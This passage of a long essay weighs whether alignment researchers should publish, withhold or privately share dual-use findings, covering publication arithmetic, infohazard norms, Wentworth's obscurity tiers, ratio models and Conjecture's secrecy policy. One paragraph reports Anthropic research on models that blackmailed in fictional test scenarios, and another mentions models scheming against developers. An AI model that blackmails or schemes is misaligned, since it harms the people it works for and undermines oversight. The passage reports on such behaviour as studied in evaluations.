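Chan accepted parts of Leake's case, agreeing that some subfields may publish too readily out of habit and that some of what people call alignment research is basically capabilities research. Chan also mentioned the argument that deep learning researchers may spend too much time tinkering and too little thinking about how to improve their models, so a small group of careful thinkers in alignment could have a disproportionate effect on capabilities. Chan did not find this argument convincing.

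### Greenblatt's arithmetic

Ryan Greenblatt set an upper limit on the harm that publishing safety research could do. More than ten times as many people seemed to be working directly on capabilities as on safety. If both groups had equally good ideas and equal research ability, moving every safety researcher to full-time capabilities work would speed up capabilities research by less than 10 percent. Safety researchers who help capabilities only by accident must contribute less than that. If they stopped publishing and all safety research slowed by 50 percent as a result, they would lose half their own progress to prevent a much smaller speedup in capabilities.

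Suppose superintelligence is 10 years away, a solution to alignment is 15 years away, and, in the most pessimistic case, published safety work speeds up capabilities by the full 10 percent. Not publishing would then delay superintelligence by one year, to 11 years from now. If it also halved the speed of alignment research, the solution would take 30 years and come 19 years too late instead of 5. With these numbers, not publishing helps only if it slows safety research by less than about 6 percent.

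Ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher was probably a low estimate. The 2023 post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated about 300 for each person working on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

That figure includes everyone in machine learning and AI, at least 100,000 people, most of whom were not trying to build more general systems. Within OpenAI, the post counted about 7 researchers on the scalable alignment team out of roughly 400 employees, so the rest of the company still outnumbered them by well over ten to one.

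Greenblatt's 50 percent, on the other hand, was an assumption. If alignment research consists mostly of steps that have to happen in order, as Leake believes, publishing speeds it up less, so not publishing does less harm. The calculation also assumes that 10 percent more people produce 10 percent more progress. They would probably produce less, which strengthens Greenblatt's conclusion.

Another commenter objected that safety research can help capabilities out of proportion to its size, citing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Greenblatt doubted the example but agreed that safety researchers could bring superintelligence much closer if their advances were far more useful to companies than research aimed directly at capability and profit. Someone else disliked the method because arguing from multipliers and percentages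 can mean discarding information people already have.

The arithmetic holds even though some ideas matter far more than others. Suppose a single idea will account for half of the next decade's progress. If safety researchers make up one in eleven of the people looking for it, and everyone looks in the same places with equal skill, they have a one in eleven chance of finding it. Their expected contribution is the same as before. It rises only if they look where others don't. Ruthenis does, since the agenda aims to learn world models differently from ordinary neural network training. So the arithmetic is more reassuring about a typical alignment paper than about a successful version of this agenda.

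### Research has to reach someone

Some alignment researchers feel comfortable publishing because they expect almost nobody outside the field to pay attention. In a LessWrong discussion of this attitude, a commenter, apparently the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, called it self-defeating.

Kosoy did not expect to build an aligned AI alone, so the work could help only if the people who eventually build artificial general intelligence know about it and use it. Even if Kosoy were one of them, the project would need money and talent, and obscure research attracts little of either. Other researchers would also have to build on the work, and many of the best candidates are in other areas of computer science. Kosoy thought the theory needed closer to 10 people than 1,000, but fame would help attract the best 10. Many researchers, including Kosoy, want recognition, so the field has to be able to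 offer it.

The reply was that people who think hard about alignment will find the right questions and look for answers, so they can find work that isn't famous. Only some results, such as tools for interpreting neural networks, need a wide audience. Kosoy answered that a group of developers might build an unaligned system if alignment research stayed obscure, but use the research if it were well known. Kosoy wasn't sure the group would be competent enough to succeed even then.

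*Notes* (Tan, 2026) describes a similar route for researchers outside AI companies. Companies have limited safety budgets, which they spend on problems that look important and solvable. Outsiders can influence that spending by showing that a problem matters or is easier than it seemed. They can also write "playbooks" that make good methods easy to adopt, provided the companies can read them.

The same fame would also bring the work to people who want it only for capabilities. Kosoy accepted this risk, judging, though without confidence, that AI built on theoretical insight, even if it arrived sooner, had a better chance of turning out well than AI built by trial and error. The argument leaves open when to publish. Developers need a method only when they are ready to use it, perhaps years after its discovery, but attracting talented people to the field requires having something to show them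 now.

### What secrecy does to research

In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, Beren (2023) describes joining the alignment community convinced that dangerous ideas should stay secret, then turning against strong secrecy norms after seeing how they worked.

Beren had often heard people call an idea extremely hazardous, then learned that machine learning researchers had published it years earlier, with mixed results. People who don't intend to pursue an idea have little reason to search the literature for it. A search can also mislead them, because academics find it hard to publish failures. An apparent gap in the literature may be an idea that several doctoral students tried and gave up on.

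Secrecy also rewards exaggeration. Someone who claims to have a dangerous idea appears brilliant and responsible, and nobody can check the claim. Leaders can defend a decision by saying the reasons are too hazardous to share. These are one person's observations, with no count of cases, but Kwa's team at MIRI had a similar experience when it received outside criticism late.

Advocates of secrecy often propose that a small trusted group see all the work and criticise it. Beren expects such a group to be overwhelmed by requests, and thinks it very unlikely to produce most of the insights that alignment needs. Einstein was a patent clerk when he did his early work, and would have had no access to physics if professors at a few elite universities had kept it to themselves. If the machine learning experts of 2012 had kept all later advances private, most of the people who have since contributed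 would never have entered the field.

One critic of this argument offered Claude Shannon as a counterexample. Shannon developed information theory largely alone, including the theorem that sets the limit on lossless compression. Another commenter thought that engineers working with encrypted messages would soon have discovered error-correcting codes without him. The critic replied that the codes were only an application, and that nobody else was close to Shannon's main idea, which was that a channel has a single capacity in bits whatever kind of message it carries.

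If alignment resembles information theory, a few people might be enough. But a trusted group has to choose its members before anyone has made the discovery, and the same critic said that Shannon surprised nearly everyone.

Newcomers have the most to lose from secrecy. One reader asked Leake how people were supposed to establish themselves as researchers without publishing. Unlike MIRI, an unknown applicant has no reputation to rely on, only their work. Another reader worried about losing the support of academics, which had been important for AI policy.

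Publishing on a forum doesn't guarantee outside criticism, though. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI safety community has built a parallel system in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving the field. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect artificial general intelligence within two years may feel they have no time for writing. An author who wants criticism from compression specialists may have to send them the paper.

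Beren would still keep some discoveries secret, such as a completely new technique that made training 100 times faster. Beren's general rule is to call an idea hazardous only if there is strong experimental evidence that it works on real systems at scale and advances capabilities more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The idea must also be new to the field and have no safety implications.

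This last condition is too strict for dual-use ideas. A compression method that made training 100 times faster and models slightly easier to read would fail it, although Beren would presumably want to keep that method private.

One reader also objected to requiring evidence at scale, because a theoretical advance could be an important step towards a new kind of AI without improving any current system. Early rockets would have performed far worse than the best aeroplanes, and a rocket component does nothing impressive until the other components exist. This reader would instead ask whether capabilities researchers are likely to publish the idea themselves before AI becomes dangerous. If they are, an alignment researcher can work on something else and wait.

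### Alignment findings inside AI companies

In May 2026 Tan wrote that AI companies probably have an "internal warehouse" of alignment findings they can never publish, because the findings are too closely related to capabilities secrets such as the details of post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). Tan suggested that this might explain why a recent Anthropic post about shaping the motivations of its model Claude contained so little detail. This was a guess, but others have noticed similar gaps.

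According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, the public knows very little, for example, about how the leading companies do character training, which teaches an AI assistant a consistent set of values and traits. How they combine safety training with reinforcement learning for capabilities could affect whether a model schemes against its developers, so outsiders who try to predict scheming lack important information. The piece also reports that some employees moderately changed their views on misalignment risk after learning how their companies train models and handle alignment problems.

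*Open Character Training* (2025) also found no rigorous, reproducible academic research on character training, although industry considered the method critical. The paper introduced the first open-source version and demonstrated it on three models with 11 personas. Outsiders can therefore reconstruct some of what companies keep private, but they have to spend time on problems the companies may already have solved.

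Companies do publish some of this work. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic reduced behaviour such as blackmail in fictional test scenarios. Training a model on about 30 million tokens of examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed admirable reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Three million tokens of advice to users with ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of the improved examples. Other developers could use these results. But the post credits part of the improvement to unspecified "more prosaic improvements" to Anthropic's training data, environments and rewards, which are probably closer to the secrets Tan had in mind.

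*On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for keeping safety methods from competitors. As a result, a company might release a model that a rival's unpublished technique would have made safer, or waste effort repeating the rival's research. The post has only limited anecdotal evidence that AI companies hoard safety methods, and it lists more ordinary reasons for unpublished work, including the time it takes to write papers. One commenter wrote that much of the companies' safety research is on scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI on tasks that people find hard to judge. The commenter thought companies probably don't want to publish this research by default because it is also useful for capabilities.

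Nobody outside AI companies can measure how much research they withhold. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) cites reporting that companies increasingly keep findings internal. It identifies 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, but this count doesn't include unpublished ones.

The missing findings matter to the dispute between Chan and Leake because it depends mostly on whether current alignment research works. In a discussion of *PSA*, a post about how few people work directly on aligning superintelligence, a commenter noted that company employees probably have private information on that question, along with incentives that could bias their judgement.

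If companies withhold alignment findings because competitors could use them, that also supports Leake's claim that alignment and capabilities are hard to separate. But it doesn't show that the findings are dangerous, since a technique can improve a rival's product without bringing superintelligence noticeably closer. Companies can still use everything posted by independent researchers who publish by default, and may share little in return. Kosoy's argument gives these researchers a reason to accept this imbalance, since the companies are the most likely to need a solution to alignment.

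## The case for deciding idea by idea

Both defaults apply one rule to all alignment ideas, but some researchers doubt that the ideas are similar enough for that. A theorem about abstraction has little in common with a faster way to train a language model, so a rule that suits one may be badly wrong for the other. In a discussion of how caution about capabilities holds back the field, one researcher described publishing ideas when the benefits seemed to outweigh the downsides and keeping the rest private. The researcher found this "super annoying and stressful" and expected never to know whether the decisions were right, but still thought it far better than a blanket policy.

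Deciding idea by idea means estimating how each idea would affect alignment and capabilities, usually before anyone has tested it. Researchers who favour this approach have therefore looked for easier ways to sort ideas.

### Obscurity, privacy and spies

In a 2022 LessWrong post, the alignment theorist John Wentworth proposed that alignment researchers match the level of privacy to each idea. He thought the hard and useful parts of alignment were largely about understanding agency and intelligence, which naturally produces insights that also help capabilities. On this view, researchers who want to do useful work can't avoid the problem by choosing safer topics.

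Wentworth thought most theory needs no active protection because hardly anyone will read it. He put the median number of citations for a piece of research, excluding self-citations, at about zero, and thought that most people who cite a paper haven't read all of it. Gao later used a similar observation to argue for publishing in general, but Wentworth wanted to know when the observation stops being true.

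He attributes the lack of interest to the *theory-practice gap*, the work needed to turn a theoretical idea into a method that demonstrably works. Most theoretical ideas do little in practice, including most of those that sound good to intelligent people. A useful one typically needs months of work, often further insights, and sometimes components that don't exist yet. In *The Plan*, Wentworth expects most of the effort of understanding concepts such as abstraction to go into crossing this gap. The gap slows down anyone who tries to apply an idea, and it gives practitioners a good reason to ignore the idea until someone shows that it works.

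An impressive demonstration removes that reason. A strong reputation can have the same effect before any demonstration, since people will read untested theory by someone whose previous work succeeded. Wentworth therefore recommends that researchers rely on obscurity only if they publish no impressive demonstrations, aren't well known outside alignment, and aren't working on anything that would immediately or directly advance capabilities by a lot.

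The researcher must keep meeting these conditions after publishing. Suppose someone posts five papers on learning abstractions, which nobody outside the field reads, and two years later uses them to build a program that beats the best text compressors. Publicizing the program would lead people to read all five papers. Wentworth concluded that anyone who relies on obscurity must commit to staying uninteresting, at least until they are confident that their earlier work wouldn't dangerously speed up capabilities. He expected this to be a serious burden only for people whose early theory turns out to matter for capabilities, which most early theory doesn't.

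Wentworth's own research could run into this problem. *The Plan* describes much of it as driven by the vision of a "thermometer of abstraction", a device that would reliably measure abstractions and present them in a standard, legible format. A working thermometer would be an impressive demonstration. So would the kind of readable world model Ruthenis wants, and the agenda would achieve nothing unless people used the model.

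Even obscure publication is too risky for a result that might directly or immediately advance capabilities, because one of a handful of readers might notice the gain and build a demonstration. Wentworth would not publish such a result and might not tell anyone about it. He expected this secrecy to be temporary in most cases, lasting until a limited test showed whether the idea mattered in the short term. He also thought it required little security, since a spy agency that copied the researcher's files would presumably not publish them, and a modest gain wouldn't enable it to build artificial general intelligence.

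Wentworth reserved serious precautions against spies for research that meets two conditions. An adversary must plausibly be paying attention, and the research must allow an immediate, direct and very large gain in capabilities, with no significant gap between theory and practice. A famous theorist's vague idea doesn't meet the second condition. He hoped few people would ever need this level of secrecy, and gave no advice on how to achieve it because he didn't think he was good at it.

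Wentworth was more relaxed than Leake about ideas that were already public. If an idea had been available for some time without catching on, he took that as strong evidence that it didn't spread easily, and thought most people could safely mention it again. He made an exception for authors with a very large following.

### Readers who know what to look for

One objection to this scheme was Kosoy's complaint that obscure research can't help anyone. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that obscurity doesn't keep ideas from the readers who matter most.

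Byrnes was worried about a few pioneers who are working on the next big idea in AI long before it arrives, not about the many practitioners who follow whatever is popular or immediately useful. In his analogy, engineers are competing to build the fastest vehicle, and a train holds the record. The newspapers follow a rival train with a new kind of track, while someone trying to build the first rocket can't continue without better heat-resistant tiles. This person ignores the train news and reads the obscure literature on tiles.

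Wentworth largely accepted the objection. He admitted that a pioneer who knew to look for technical work on abstraction could easily find his, because there was so little of it, and could recognise the right theory after a few days' attention, without a demonstration. He had some hope that anyone who found his work would also come across the arguments about alignment and take them seriously, but he didn't think this ruled out careless pioneers. One commenter read well-known scientists for their insights while ignoring their views on alignment, and expected others to read alignment posts the same way.

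Byrnes's ideal policy would be to work out the whole route to artificial general intelligence, tell nobody, and then avoid publishing anything that lies on it, however useless it looks today. He acknowledged that the first step is hard. Completing it would also leave the researcher with a secret far more dangerous than any of the papers in question. In practice, people can only guess at the route. A researcher who believes, as Ruthenis does, that compression leads to general intelligence has an unusually strong reason to think that a better compression method lies on that route.

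Another commenter worried about work that becomes dangerous gradually. A theorist might publish a series of small results because each looks harmless, then combine them with a new insight and see a large gain in capabilities. Even if the theorist keeps that insight private, 95 percent of what the breakthrough requires is already public, and someone else may supply the remaining 5 percent without realising what it completes.

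Wentworth guessed that if 95 percent of the insights were published, someone outside his circle would put the idea into practice about 10 percent sooner on average. If all of them were published without an impressive demonstration, it would happen perhaps 20 percent sooner. A ten-year wait would become nine years in the first case and eight in the second. He compared the published work to a software library that is 95 percent complete. Nobody uses it, and a programmer who needs what it does will probably start from scratch. Few people use even a finished library if nobody shows what it can do.

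These percentages are guesses, and they fit an average outsider better than Byrnes's pioneer, who would welcome a library that was already mostly written. They also date from 2022, when AI systems could not yet read a whole forum and test the ideas in it.

Wentworth accepted part of the argument, that research on abstraction is most likely to help capabilities if it is good enough to help alignment, so researchers will most regret publishing work that succeeds. The commenter also asked what would happen if the theorist had to give an impressive demonstration to win support. Wentworth answered that money could buy attention instead, and that hundreds of millions of dollars were probably already available for a project that was worthwhile enough.

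Another commenter pointed out that authors can't guarantee their work will stay obscure, even if they avoid publicity themselves. Other alignment researchers may build on a result, and the last person in the chain may give a demonstration that draws attention to it. This commenter saw a real danger that early alignment researchers could contribute to a catastrophe, but still recommended working mostly in public because secrecy would make collaboration, recruitment and funding too difficult.

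### Comparing alignment with capabilities

Wentworth's scheme is mostly for estimating how far an idea will spread, and is less help in judging whether that would be good. For the latter, a commenter in the same discussion mentioned a rule of thumb that researchers should publish anything that helps alignment more, relative to capabilities, than the average piece of research does. Almost any alignment paper would pass, because a lot of research, such as work on computer hardware, does nothing for alignment.

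The commenter wasn't sure about the rule and described a simple model of when it would hold. In the model, AI arrives once the world has done C units of capability research. It is aligned if at least A units of alignment research have been done by then, and misaligned otherwise. Everyone else produces r units of alignment research for every unit of capability research.

Without the new paper, the world has rC units of alignment research when AI arrives. Now suppose the paper adds a units of alignment and c units of capability. The rest of the world has only C − c units of capability research left to do before AI arrives, and it produces r(C − c) units of alignment research along the way. With the paper's own contribution, the final total is

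r(C − c) + a = rC + (a − rc).

The paper therefore changes the total by a − rc, so it helps if a/c is greater than r.

Suppose that alignment takes 100 units, AI arrives after 1,000 units of capability research, and r is 0.095. The world reaches only 95 units of alignment and fails. A paper with a = 6 and c = 10 adds 6 units but removes 0.95 by making AI arrive slightly sooner, so the total rises to 100.05, which is just enough. If the paper still has a = 6 but contributes 100 units of capability, the loss is 9.5 units and the total falls to 91.5.

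Leake's argument about time has the same form. The idea in the earlier example saved 3 years on capabilities and 2 on alignment. Measuring research in years sets r to 1, so the idea changes the total by 2 − 3 = −1.

Whether r is the right standard depends on what researchers are uncertain about. A paper can change the outcome only if the world is close to the line between success and failure, where rC roughly equals A. If researchers know r but not how hard alignment is, they should compare a/c with r. If they know A and C but not how much alignment research the world will do, the paper matters only if r is close to A/C, so they should compare a/c with A/C.

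The two tests can disagree. Take A = 100 and C = 1,000 again, but suppose that the world currently produces only 0.01 units of alignment per unit of capability. A paper with a = 1 and c = 50 easily passes the first test, since its ratio of 0.02 is greater than 0.01. It raises the final total from 10 to 10.5, still far short of the 100 needed. Now suppose r rises to 0.1, so that the total would reach exactly 100 without the paper. The same paper reduces it to 96 and causes the failure. An average dominated by pure capability research sets a low standard, and a researcher who hopes the average will improve shouldn't rely on it.

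Another commenter suggested requiring a paper to solve a larger fraction of the remaining alignment problem than of the remaining capability problem. This is equivalent to the comparison with A/C. The paper in the last example solves 1 percent of alignment and 5 percent of capabilities, so it fails.

### What the model leaves out

All of this assumes that research comes in units that people can add together. The commenter who proposed the model called that assumption dubious. Two halves of an alignment theory may be worth nothing separately, and a capability result may be useless until someone invents the component that goes with it.

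*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* replaces the two totals with a technology tree, as in a strategy game, where discovering one thing makes others possible. Some branches lead to a superintelligence that turns out well and others to one that doesn't. Whether a result is good or bad depends on what it leads to and on what other people are trying to reach. The post describes alignment research that makes existing products 5 percent better as less concerning than research that unlocks an entirely new capability.

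Compression belongs with what the post calls instrumental research, which contributes one part of an alignment strategy and which other people can use without the rest. The post's example is robustness, a system's ability to cope with unusual inputs. ICML 2022, a large machine learning conference, had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper would be about a fiftieth of that year's work. Few of those papers had much to do with superintelligence, and the post estimates that an alignment researcher working on the kind of robustness that does has only about ten effective competitors. That estimate is rough, but it is a reason to think c may be larger than the size of the alignment field suggests. Truesight, the ability to recognise a familiar thing in a new form, is close to robustness and would have the same problem.

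The model also leaves out time, so an idea can score very well in units and still leave too little time to finish alignment. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares rejects the argument that research is good on balance if it advances alignment more than capabilities. He imagines that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of them, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If artificial general intelligence is 26 years away, there is just enough time. An idea that brings it 2 years closer is fatal, even if it completes all 900 of the shared person-years.

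Soares doesn't claim that these numbers are realistic. He uses them to explain why it matters which part of alignment an idea helps with. Many people can observe the behaviour of current AI models at the same time, whereas developing new concepts may require a generation of researchers who grew up with the old ones. If compression theory belongs to the slow part, advancing it is more valuable than the model suggests. Soares felt more positive about unusual theoretical work of this kind than about mainstream research, and wanted more people to do it, provided they didn't publish large advances that were especially likely to bring artificial general intelligence closer. He thought unusual research was less likely than mainstream work to speed up AI, but could speed it up more if it did, because nobody else was about to have the same idea.

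A paper that adds nothing to capabilities can still do harm that the model leaves out. One commenter imagined publishing a method that solves a large part of alignment. If rich organisations wrongly decide that the method solves all of alignment, they may build a powerful system they would otherwise have delayed.

The model's greatest practical weakness is that nobody can measure a or c. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* proposes a similar ratio of benefit to harm but notes that hard numbers for it are essentially impossible to find. It also cautions against trusting people's intuitions about their own important ideas. A commenter on Soares's note gave a reason for this distrust: most of the ways research might help alignment haven't happened yet, so an author can reach any conclusion and will want to conclude that the work is good. The model can still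 show which assumption a decision depends on. For example, a researcher who would publish only if c is below 10 knows that the value of c is the point to debate.

### Judging interpretability papers

In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked which findings researchers should publish in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks carry out their computations. They looked for signs that people can recognise without numbers. According to a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, they had begun discussing the question partly because of a paper called H3, which people saw as a capability advance from interpretability.

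Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that there is no general answer to whether a finding should be shared, and that the decision depends mainly on how much it helps alignment compared with how much it could help capabilities. An interpretability finding can help capabilities by directly suggesting a better network, giving other researchers an idea for one, or letting developers see sooner whether a change has worked.

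They considered foundational insights the riskiest, because these can lead to major changes in how people design or train networks. Methods for detecting something inside a network seemed safer. Probing, for example, tests whether a network's internal activity contains a particular piece of information. Further evidence for a known result, such as another example of a previously described type of circuit, seemed to carry very little risk.

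The author also has to decide how many people need to see the finding. Most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small group working on similar problems. A post on an alignment forum reaches this group and relatively few outsiders, unless it becomes popular on social media. A conference paper reaches a larger, more mixed audience and earns its author academic credit. Hobbhahn and Chan would widely publish work with little potential to advance capabilities and show the rest to a few trusted people first.

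They knew of very few capability gains that had come from interpreting networks, but this did little to reassure them. They thought interpretability may have been too weak to help with anything, and that better tools would probably help both alignment and capabilities. They also warned that even if several minor papers do no harm, that is little evidence that a major one would be harmless. More recent evidence is less reassuring. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, sustained study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates tokens to one another, has led to many fundamental improvements.

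Lucius, a contributor to the post, thought alignment required understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without any training, that was roughly as good as GPT-2. Lucius expected that level of insight to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements. Ruthenis's chain of readable definitions would be this sort of achievement. A commenter on the post doubted that anyone could identify in advance the few insights that help alignment more than capabilities, and thought the difference might become clear only years after publication. If so, judging each idea separately would be little better than guessing.

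Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research, thought such worries could paralyse people. Nanda would ask whether a result directly helps a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of networks, and would mostly ignore less direct effects. This test is much easier to apply than a ratio. Nanda also thought that choosing what to research mattered more than choosing what to publish, because work that would be harmful to publish was probably not worth doing. Stephen Casper, another contributor, largely agreed.

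The benefit of publishing also depends on the type of finding. A forum writer known as 1a3orn pointed out that interpretability consists partly of software tools, which become good because thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes. A secret tool doesn't get those improvements. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant everyone could easily look inside their models. A mathematical insight loses less by staying private, since it doesn't need thousands of users to become correct.

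### A theorem, a training gain and a sketch

Three hypothetical results from compression research show how far these tests agree.

Suppose a researcher proves that, under certain conditions, any two sufficiently good compressors of the same data must discover the same abstractions. The result would matter to alignment because it would give people a reason to expect an AI system's concepts to resemble their own. Wentworth's scheme would allow an unknown author to post it without a demonstration. Nanda's test would also allow it, since the theorem adds understanding and gives a capabilities researcher nothing to run. But the pioneer Byrnes describes might be looking for exactly this result, and Hobbhahn and Chan warn about foundational insights. If the proof only shows that the shared abstractions exist, publishing seems right, because theory can't be scored simply and needs other people to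 check it. If the proof also contains a fast procedure for finding them, the author has a compression algorithm and should make the disclosure decision on that basis.

Suppose next that someone finds a change to the training method that lowers a small language model's average loss from 3 bits per token to 2.9 with the same computing power. Perplexity falls from 8 to about 7.5. The change reveals nothing about what the model has learned, so a is close to zero while c is not, and the result fails every version of the ratio test. It also fails Nanda's test. Wentworth would have the researcher keep it private, since a company could try it in its next training run. Spies would not be a concern, because the gain is useful but far from enormous. Under Beren's more permissive rule, the change would count as hazardous only after evidence from large systems, which an independent researcher usually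 can't afford to collect. But keeping this result private would deprive the alignment field of almost nothing, so there is little reason to take even a small risk by publishing it.

A sketch is harder to judge. It might explain in three pages, without code or experiments, how the problems of truesight and dataset-assembly might solve each other. Ruthenis would want the author to send it privately. The gap between theory and practice would keep most readers from using it, but a pioneer who had solved everything else might need only those three pages. Testing would also take less time than usual, because anyone who manages to build the program can measure its success in bits within hours.

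In the race model, a low chance of working doesn't make the sketch safe to post. If the idea has a 2 percent chance of working, its expected benefit to alignment and its expected contribution to capabilities are both a fiftieth of what they would be if it were certain to work. Their ratio stays the same, so if posting a working idea would do more harm than good, posting the sketch would too in expectation, though the expected harm would be much smaller.

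A small private test would settle some of this. If the method fails, the author can publish the sketch and the failure so that others don't waste time trying it. If it works, the author knows what to protect, but has also done some of the work of turning the sketch into a working method, and the idea was safer while that work was undone. A commenter asked Wentworth whether someone in a similar position, with a promising way to make networks recognise unfamiliar inputs, should run a large demonstration to see if it works and then tell no one.

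Many sketches are too vague to test, and their writers mainly need someone to tell them what is wrong. That feedback is valuable whether or not the idea would have worked, since it might save a year of effort. A few discreet readers who know the subject can provide it without a public post.

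## The case for sharing with trusted people first

Before deciding whether to publish an idea or keep it secret, an author can show it to two or three discreet people, who can help decide how widely to share it. These readers can give much of the feedback that a public discussion would. One of them may recognise the idea from an old paper or find the step that fails, both of which authors are bad at doing themselves. Kwa would have left MIRI's project sooner if the team had talked earlier to one well-chosen critic, Shlegeris, which it could have done without posting publicly.

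The approach depends on finding people who deserve the trust, and who will still deserve it if the idea turns out to work.

### Trade secrets and good intentions

In the comments on *Research Agenda*, the reader who had warned that someone might build a better predictor into an agent also asked how Ruthenis would prevent it. The reader gave the example of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which developers almost immediately combined with reinforcement learning to make agents. The reader expected any company or group to do the same with a finished world model, unless Ruthenis worked alone and had a very strong will.

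Ruthenis thought the straightforward approach was to share dual-use material only with people who properly understand the risk from artificial general intelligence, "can avoid babbling about it in public", and would be useful contributors. Ruthenis added that groups manage to keep commercial secrets, and that this would be much the same with somewhat higher stakes. A reader replied that AI people are notoriously bad at this, and that the people running OpenAI or Anthropic would probably have said similar things when their organisations were starting out. The reader was not questioning Ruthenis's motives, and Ruthenis claimed to be "painfully aware of all the skulls lying around".

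The reader was worried that insiders would use the idea themselves, and the comparison with trade secrets doesn't really answer that. A company that guards a recipe keeps it from competitors, but its own staff use it every day. Similarly, a group could keep a compression method secret and still build an agent with it, perhaps because it needed money or thought a rival was close. Choosing members who understand the risk helps a little, but the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic talked about that risk from the beginning and still built advanced AI systems.

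Members of an informal circle also usually have less reason to keep a secret than the employees in this comparison. Employees keep commercial secrets partly because they have signed contracts and their employer profits from exclusivity. Members of an informal circle have usually signed nothing and might improve their reputation by talking.

Still, the reader's objection applies mostly to a working method. Someone who checks whether a three-page sketch makes sense can't build anything from it yet, and will most likely find that the idea doesn't work. The temptation grows as the research succeeds, so a group trusted to criticise the sketch may not be trustworthy enough to be given the finished algorithm.

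Steven Byrnes, who often begs people not to reverse-engineer the neocortex, the part of the brain that does much of human thinking, thought that Ruthenis's agenda would end up somewhere similar if it succeeded. In the same discussion, Byrnes grudgingly accepted such work from someone who would keep the results very secret unless they had a great theory of how sharing them would help, and who had good judgement about that. When Ruthenis thanked Byrnes for the vote of confidence, Byrnes pointed out that the sentence had been conditional. Byrnes hoped that they both had good judgement, but said it was hard to know.

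The two nevertheless agreed to continue part of the conversation by e-mail. Each had a long public record that the other could read, which is probably the best evidence available for deciding whom to trust. Such a record shows whether someone understands the subject and takes the risk seriously, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do with a valuable secret.

### A network across organisations

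In 2023, Soares still supported interpretability research, as he long had, but thought researchers should not do all of it in the open indefinitely. He proposed a network of people from different organisations who would share freely with one another and commit to not using their understanding to push the capabilities frontier.

This comes closer to answering the reader's objection, because members would make promises about how they use an idea as well as whom they tell. Soares did not explain how the network would admit members or what would happen if one later joined a capabilities team. An AI company employee who learned a better compression method from the network would also struggle to ignore it at work, even with good intentions.

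Soares's argument was largely about timing. He guessed that interpretability was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would hinder the growth the field needed. But if the field succeeded enough to matter, he expected it to stumble on serious capability improvements before it solved the problem, so it would have to start working in private before then. He accepted that publishing could in principle bring powerful AI sooner and still improve the odds of it going well, but he doubted it would in practice.

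On this view, a network would be most useful if it existed before anyone had a dangerous result to share. People who already know each other can discuss a discovery the day they make it, whereas someone who has to find trustworthy colleagues afterwards may be tempted to tell whoever is available. The difficulty is that researchers have to notice they are approaching such a result while they are still publishing. Soares wrote that he had no good solutions and considered it much more important to stop the open publication of direct capabilities research.

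### How Conjecture organised its secrets

Conjecture, an alignment start-up in London, had already written detailed rules for this kind of sharing. It published them as its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), partly so that other organisations could adopt similar ones. Two people from different groups can speak more freely if both know what each may repeat and to whom.

The policy starts from a calculation about group size. Suppose each of 30 people keeps all the organisation's secrets with probability p. If their lapses are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is p³⁰. That is 74 percent when p is 99 percent, 21 percent when p is 95 percent, and 4 percent when p is 90 percent. Conjecture concluded that secrets would leak if everyone in the company knew them.

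A smaller circle can make up for less reliable members. Five people who are each 95 percent reliable have a 77 percent chance of keeping a secret, slightly better than 30 people who are each 99 percent reliable. Five people provide less criticism than 30, but not proportionally less. If each reader independently has a 30 percent chance of spotting a fatal flaw in an idea, five readers will find it 83 percent of the time and 30 readers almost always. If each reader is 95 percent reliable, going from five readers to 30 raises the chance of finding the flaw by about 17 percentage points and lowers the chance of keeping the secret by 56.

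In practice, lapses are not independent, because one careless message can reach a whole group and one person's caution can make colleagues more careful. Conjecture also noted that people can keep a secret for a month more easily than for ten years. If five people each have an independent 2 percent chance of leaking in any given year, the secret has a 95 percent chance of surviving six months but only a 60 percent chance of surviving five years. A secret is therefore more likely to survive the weeks needed to criticise a sketch than the years needed for Ruthenis's agenda.

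Conjecture gives every project one of three disclosure levels. Only people named in an access document may know about a *secret* project, and they can include people outside the company. They may agree in writing to release certain facts more widely, but must keep everything else secret. A *private* project may be shared with whole groups, such as everyone at Conjecture and at one other alignment organisation. Staff may not post about it on forums, and Conjecture advised them to use this level sparingly because the boundaries of a group are vague. Staff may share a *public* project with anyone, but should still use discretion.

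These levels resemble the ones Wentworth proposed for individual researchers, but a company also needs to settle who assigns them. Conjecture appointed its chief executive, Connor Leahy, as coordinator, with access to every secret and private project, and listed successors for the role. The coordinator and the leader of a new project discuss what it covers, where information about it already exists, who knows about it and who should know, and then choose a level. Anyone can ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Any new technical or conceptual project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret.

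The project's leader starts the process of adding someone to a secret. Existing members can then object, and the coordinator settles any disagreement. Making a secret project private requires the consent of every member and the coordinator. Publishing a private project requires the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was approaching possible reviewers at the time and gave Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Hubinger and Wentworth as examples. A project can also be made more secret, but Conjecture warned that this could draw attention to it.

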